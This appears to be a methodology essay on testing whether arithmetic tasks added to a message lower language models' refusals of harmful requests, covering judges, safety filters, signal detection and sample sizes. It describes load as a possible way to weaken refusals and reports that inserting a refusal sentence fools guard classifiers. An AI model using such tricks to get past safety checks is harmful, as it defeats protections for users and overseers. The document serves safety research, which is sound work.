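| Easy sums | The same easy sums | Solve them | Ignored sums | Presence of a task |
| Hard sums | Hard sums of equal length | Solve them | Easy sums | Load |

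If neutral text alone lowers refusals, length is enough to explain the drop. If only text made of sums lowers them, the digits or the look of schoolwork must matter. The ignored sums correspond to Emura and Sugawara's noisy single task. If refusals fall when the model has to solve the same sums, that would fit the aim account, and a further fall with hard sums would fit the resource account.

The request has to be worded identically in every test, because a small change in what it asks for can affect refusals more than anything else in the message. Jordan took 265 requests that models had sometimes refused and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the topic instead of something usable, such as instructions. The models then answered 263 of them every time.

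### Harder sums that are no longer

The usual way to make a sum harder is to use longer numbers, which also adds text. Adding more carries may make a sum harder without making it longer. For example, adding 4,213,502,146 and 3,524,271,632 requires no carries, while adding 4,876,958,679 and 3,587,496,754 requires one in every column except the leftmost. Both sums have two ten-digit numbers and a ten-digit answer. The second kind may not be harder for a model, so a pilot should confirm that the model makes more mistakes or uses more reasoning tokens on it.

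The instructions also have to treat the request the same way in every version. None should say that the sums matter more, as Emura and Sugawara's did, or that the model must answer.

Hard sums may also lead a reasoning model to produce longer traces, even when the message is the same length, so the experimenter should record the length of each trace and repeat the experiment with reasoning switched off. The output limit must also be high. Jordan found that, with a limit below 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol could use them all on hidden reasoning and return no visible text. If that happened mostly with hard sums, it would look like an effect of load on refusals.

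### Before or after the request

The sums should come before the request in half of the messages and after it in the other half, because a model that decides to refuse while reading should react differently from one that has to reason first. The position of the neutral text has to vary in the same way. Four kinds of added text in two positions, plus the request alone, make nine versions of each request.

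The sums and the request should be in the same message, because an earlier exchange can change refusals by itself. Jordan asked nine models for unflattering opinions about institutions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Models complied less often, by 17.8 percentage points on average, when they had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. The same kind of opening had no such effect on requests from public collections, so an experimenter couldn't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

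### Refused, answered, ignored or garbled

Because a model doing sums may skip the request or answer it with nonsense, the experimenter should count four outcomes separately, as in this invented example with 100 harmful requests:

| Outcome | Alone | With hard sums |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 95 | 85 |
| Answered it | 5 | 5 |
| Ignored it | 0 | 8 |
| Garbled | 0 | 2 |

An experimenter who counts every response without a refusal as compliance would report that compliance tripled, from 5% to 15%, while one who counts only harmful answers would report no change. Neither count would show that the model sometimes forgot or skipped the request.

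Garbled text is probably a minor problem in ordinary tests. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two people checked 67 answers that an automatic judge had counted as successful attacks, and both found four of them incoherent. Incoherent answers could be more common when the model is also doing hard arithmetic.

Some answers don't fit clearly into refusal or compliance. Jordan also used the labels "partial", for a watered-down answer, and "clarify", for a question back to the user. The experimenter could keep these labels and repeat the analysis, counting partial answers first as refusals and then as compliance. If the conclusion changes, it depends on how partial answers are counted.

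#### Which part of the system refused?

A commercial chatbot can refuse at three layers. A filter may stop the request before or while the model responds, the model may write a refusal itself, or a second filter may block the finished answer. Of the 7,664 prompts that Jordan sent to Claude Opus 5, the first filter stopped 794 and the model refused 790, so the model wrote only about half of what a user would see as refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had almost none.

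Adding arithmetic to a message could make a filter more or less likely to block it, which would change the refusal rate even if the model behaved exactly as before. Jordan could distinguish the filter's blocks from refusals written by the model because the provider's interface reports why a response stopped. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using models with downloadable weights, which they can run without any filter.

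### Can an automatic judge score the answers?

The experiment would produce too many answers for people to read, so a program would have to score most of them. The simplest method is to search for typical refusal phrases. In Jordan's screening, this method measured a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, compared with 20.9% from two AI judges, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It undercounted refusals by Opus 5, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because that model tends to refuse in a conversational style.

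AI judges do better on ordinary answers. The judge that Li and colleagues used agreed with human labels of whether a model had complied on 95 of 100 answers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a trained classifier called WildGuard agreed with each human annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, while phrase matching did consistently worse. Most of the disputed answers gave partial help.

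But the choice of judge can matter a lot. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 answers that people had labelled. A classifier built for the task found 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three small general-purpose models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. Larger judges would probably miss fewer, though Gao did not test any.

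#### Apologies about the sums

Mixed answers are harder to judge, and a dual task will produce many of them. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard models, which label text as harmful or harmless. They added a refusal sentence to harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. When placed at the start, at least one of three refusal sentences changed WildGuard's verdict to harmless on 37.7% of 282 harmful answers. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, did this on only 0.7%.

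The likely cause is the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, none of them labeled "harmful", so the classifier could learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety. Two guards trained on more varied safe answers changed their verdicts only about 5% of the time, close to their rates with the control sentences. Gao found the same weakness in the three general-purpose judges, which changed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts after a single refusal sentence.

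A judge could mistake an apology about the arithmetic for a refusal. For example, a model might write that it can't work out a total exactly and then answer the harmful request in full. Harder sums would presumably lead to more of these apologies, and so to more errors by the judge, which could hide a real fall in refusals.

An experimenter could test for this by adding apologies about arithmetic to answers with known labels and checking whether the verdicts change. The judge should also see the request, and rate how the model handled it separately from how it handled the sums. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, showed their judge only the answer, so that their instructions to the model could not influence the judge. With two tasks, a judge that saw only the answer could not notice that a request had gone unanswered.

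People should then label a sample of answers from every version, not just from the requests sent alone. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests whether or not it also does arithmetic, but the judge detects 90% of the harmful answers when they stand alone and 70% when they follow a page of totals. The measured rates would be 9% and 7%, and arithmetic would seem to make the model safer.

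### Checking that the load was real

The model's arithmetic answers should be scored separately. If a model gets most of the easy sums right and somewhat fewer of the hard ones, it was probably trying to solve them, and the sums meant to be hard were harder for it. If it gets almost none right, it may have made up the totals. Gupta and colleagues' load score can't replace this check because it hardly changes with difficulty.

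The model should also solve the same sums on their own. If its arithmetic is worse when a harmful request is present, the two tasks interfere, even if its refusals stay the same.

Emura and Sugawara analysed only the trials with correct sums. In a study of refusals, doing the same could show an effect that doesn't exist, because some models may refuse the whole message, sums included. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers ten, with or without sums, and that it does the sums correctly in all ten answers but in only half of its refusals. Discarding the trials without correct sums leaves 45 refusals and ten answers. The refusal rate then appears to fall from 90% to 82%, even though the model refused the same requests with and without sums.

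The main analysis should therefore keep every trial, including those with wrong or missing totals. Jordan similarly kept trials in which a model did not refuse the large request meant to precede a smaller one, and reported results without those trials only as a check.

Dropping trials also means comparing the versions on different requests. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of AI judges, has a similar problem because some judges refuse to give a verdict. It repeats each comparison using only the items that all the judges answered, then again counting every refusal against the judge. An experimenter could likewise repeat the analysis using only requests whose sums the model solved in every version. This would keep the requests the same, but could still over-represent those that a model seldom refuses outright.

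### Worse at recognising harm, or less willing to refuse?

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Applied to refusals, the theory assumes that each request produces a signal of harm, which is stronger on average for harmful requests, and that the model refuses when the signal passes a threshold.

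Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.95) ≈ 1.64. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The first quantity, d-prime, is the distance between the average signals from the two kinds of request. The second, the criterion, is how strong the signal must be for the model to refuse, so a higher value means that the model refuses less. The table applies the formulas to a model that isn't doing sums and to two possible results for one that is.

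| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| With sums, result A | 88% | 4% | 2.93 | +0.29 |
| With sums, result B | 88% | 10% | 2.46 | +0.05 |

Refusals of harmful requests fall by seven points in both results. In result A, refusals of harmless requests also fall and d-prime stays the same, so the model only needs stronger signs of harm before it refuses. In result B, the model refuses harmless requests as often as before, so its refusals separate harmful from harmless requests less well. Testing only harmful requests could not distinguish A from B.

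Borderline requests don't fit these formulas because it isn't clear whether refusing one is a hit or a mistake. Their refusal rates are still useful, but the experimenter should report them separately.

#### What instructions and filler text do

Changes to the rest of the message often shift a model's criterion for refusing. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models system prompts with different priorities. The average criterion was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. Making the instructions more specific lowered the criterion from 0.51 to 0.36 but left d-prime at about 2.4. If an instruction to solve sums works similarly, result A is more likely than result B.

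Neutral text can also shift a model's refusal criterion. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the effect of attaching a blank image to a request in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, but they also tested a repeated neutral passage with no image. They used 17 models, some both with and without reasoning, for a total of 22 set-ups. The passage shifted the criterion by at least 0.2 in 12 set-ups, making the model refuse more in ten and less in two.

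In one of these models, Gemma-3-12B, the neutral passage also reduced d-prime by 0.57, from 2.42. That is a larger loss than in result B, even though the model did no arithmetic. The filler's position also mattered. In another model, MiMo-VL-7B-RL without reasoning, filler lowered the tendency to refuse by 0.73 when it came before the request and by 0.91 when it came after.

#### What d-prime leaves out

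Gupta and Tanwisuth warn that d-prime, calculated this way, measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request and doesn't directly measure whether the model recognises harm. A model could recognise every harmful request and still answer some of them. To test recognition separately, the experimenter could rerun the same messages and ask the model to label each request harmful or harmless instead of responding to it. If the labels stay accurate while the refusals get worse, the arithmetic has affected something that comes after recognition.

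The formulas also fail when a model refuses everything or nothing, because *z*(1) and *z*(0) are infinite. The usual correction adds half a refusal to the count and one to the number of requests, *n*:

*H* = (refusals + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

The corrected value depends on how many requests the test includes. A model that refuses 15 out of 15 harmful requests gets *z*(*H*) = 1.86, while one that refuses 430 out of 430 gets 3.05. Every condition should therefore include the same number of requests.

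### Requests that can change

If a model refuses every harmful request both with and without arithmetic, the experiment can't show whether arithmetic weakened its tendency to refuse. When refusal rates are close to 100%, real changes in that tendency look small in percentage points. A fall from 99% to 97% lowers d-prime by 0.45, almost as much as the fall from 95% to 88% in result B.

Harmless requests can have the opposite problem. The six models in Jordan's screening refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older collection, so their refusal rates had almost no room to fall. FalseReject is more useful because refusal rates on it ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%.

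Few requests are so borderline that a model might either refuse or answer them. Jordan took the prompts that each model had refused, excluding those from the harmful collections, and gave each one to the model four more times. A prompt counted as movable if the model sometimes refused it and sometimes didn't. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.9% of the prompts were movable (9 of 462), and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.0% were (105 of 702). These figures are rough because the two judges disagreed most about these answers. Under other reasonable rules, GPT-5.6 Sol's share ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%.

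An experimenter could select only movable requests in advance. This would make a small effect easier to detect, but it would exaggerate the effect on ordinary requests. The experimenter would also need to measure again how the model handles each request alone, because some requests look movable partly by chance and will return to their usual outcome when retested. Jordan's movable prompts got compliant answers 42.3% of the time during selection and 23.1% afterwards, with nothing added to the message. Comparing the results with arithmetic to the rate during selection would have made arithmetic appear to strengthen refusals.

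### How many requests, and how many tries?

Suppose that arithmetic lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, with different requests in each condition, the experimenter needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

requests per condition. With *p*₁ = 0.95 and *p*₂ = 0.90, this gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. A free software library described in *evalci* (2026) does calculations of this kind. If the experimenter tests all four comparisons in the design and divides the significance level by four to allow for that, the number rises to about 610.

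Comparing easy and hard sums requires many more requests, because the difficulty of the sums may add only a little to the effect of having a task at all. Detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 80% with easy sums to 76% with hard ones would take about 1,680 requests per condition, nearly three times as many as the three collections of harmful requests contain.

Sending the same requests in every version means the experiment needs far fewer of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference for each question instead of comparing two averages, because some questions are harder than others for every model. The same reasoning applies to one model in two conditions. If 6% of the requests change from refused to answered and 1% change the other way, about 220 requests are enough to detect the fall from 95% to 90%. Detecting the smaller fall from 80% to 76%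 takes about 590 of the 601 available requests if 8% change from refused to answered and 4% change the other way.

Changes in d-prime are harder to detect than changes in the refusal rate for harmful requests, because d-prime also includes the uncertainty about harmless requests. Suppose the true refusal rate stays at 10% for harmless requests and falls from 95% to 90% for harmful ones. An experiment with 430 separate requests of each kind in each condition would have only about an even chance of detecting the drop in d-prime.

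#### More requests or more repeats?

Models often give different answers to the same request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a test with one answer per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least ten answers per prompt when individual classifications matter. Repeating the test also helps identify effects that disappear on a second run, as one did in Dai and Fan's counting test.

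For an average across many requests, though, new requests help more than repeats. In Jordan's data on Opus 5, 60 questions asked once each gave a margin of error of 12.9 points, while ten questions asked ten times each gave 19.4 points, despite using more answers. Miller works out an example in which a model's chance of success varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question *K* times multiplies the variance of the average score by

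(1 + 2/*K*) / 3.

Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Repeats should help even less with refusals, since most requests get nearly the same outcome every time.

The experimenter has to treat repeated answers to one request as a group. Counting 430 requests with ten answers each as 4,300 independent results would make the margin of error look far too small. A request also shouldn't count as a failure just because one of many answers lacked a refusal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeatedly submitting the same harmful requests with no attack appeared to succeed 100% of the time when answers were checked only for refusal phrases, and 50% of the time when an AI judged them.

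Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and setting it to zero would make them more consistent. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it can change the average result and increase the differences between questions. A model that refuses a request 60% of the time would always refuse it at temperature zero, and a small effect of arithmetic on that request might disappear.

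With 600 requests of each kind, nine versions and one answer per version, the experiment needs 16,200 answers per model. Jordan collected 45,984 answers in just the first screening for the single-author door-in-the-face study.
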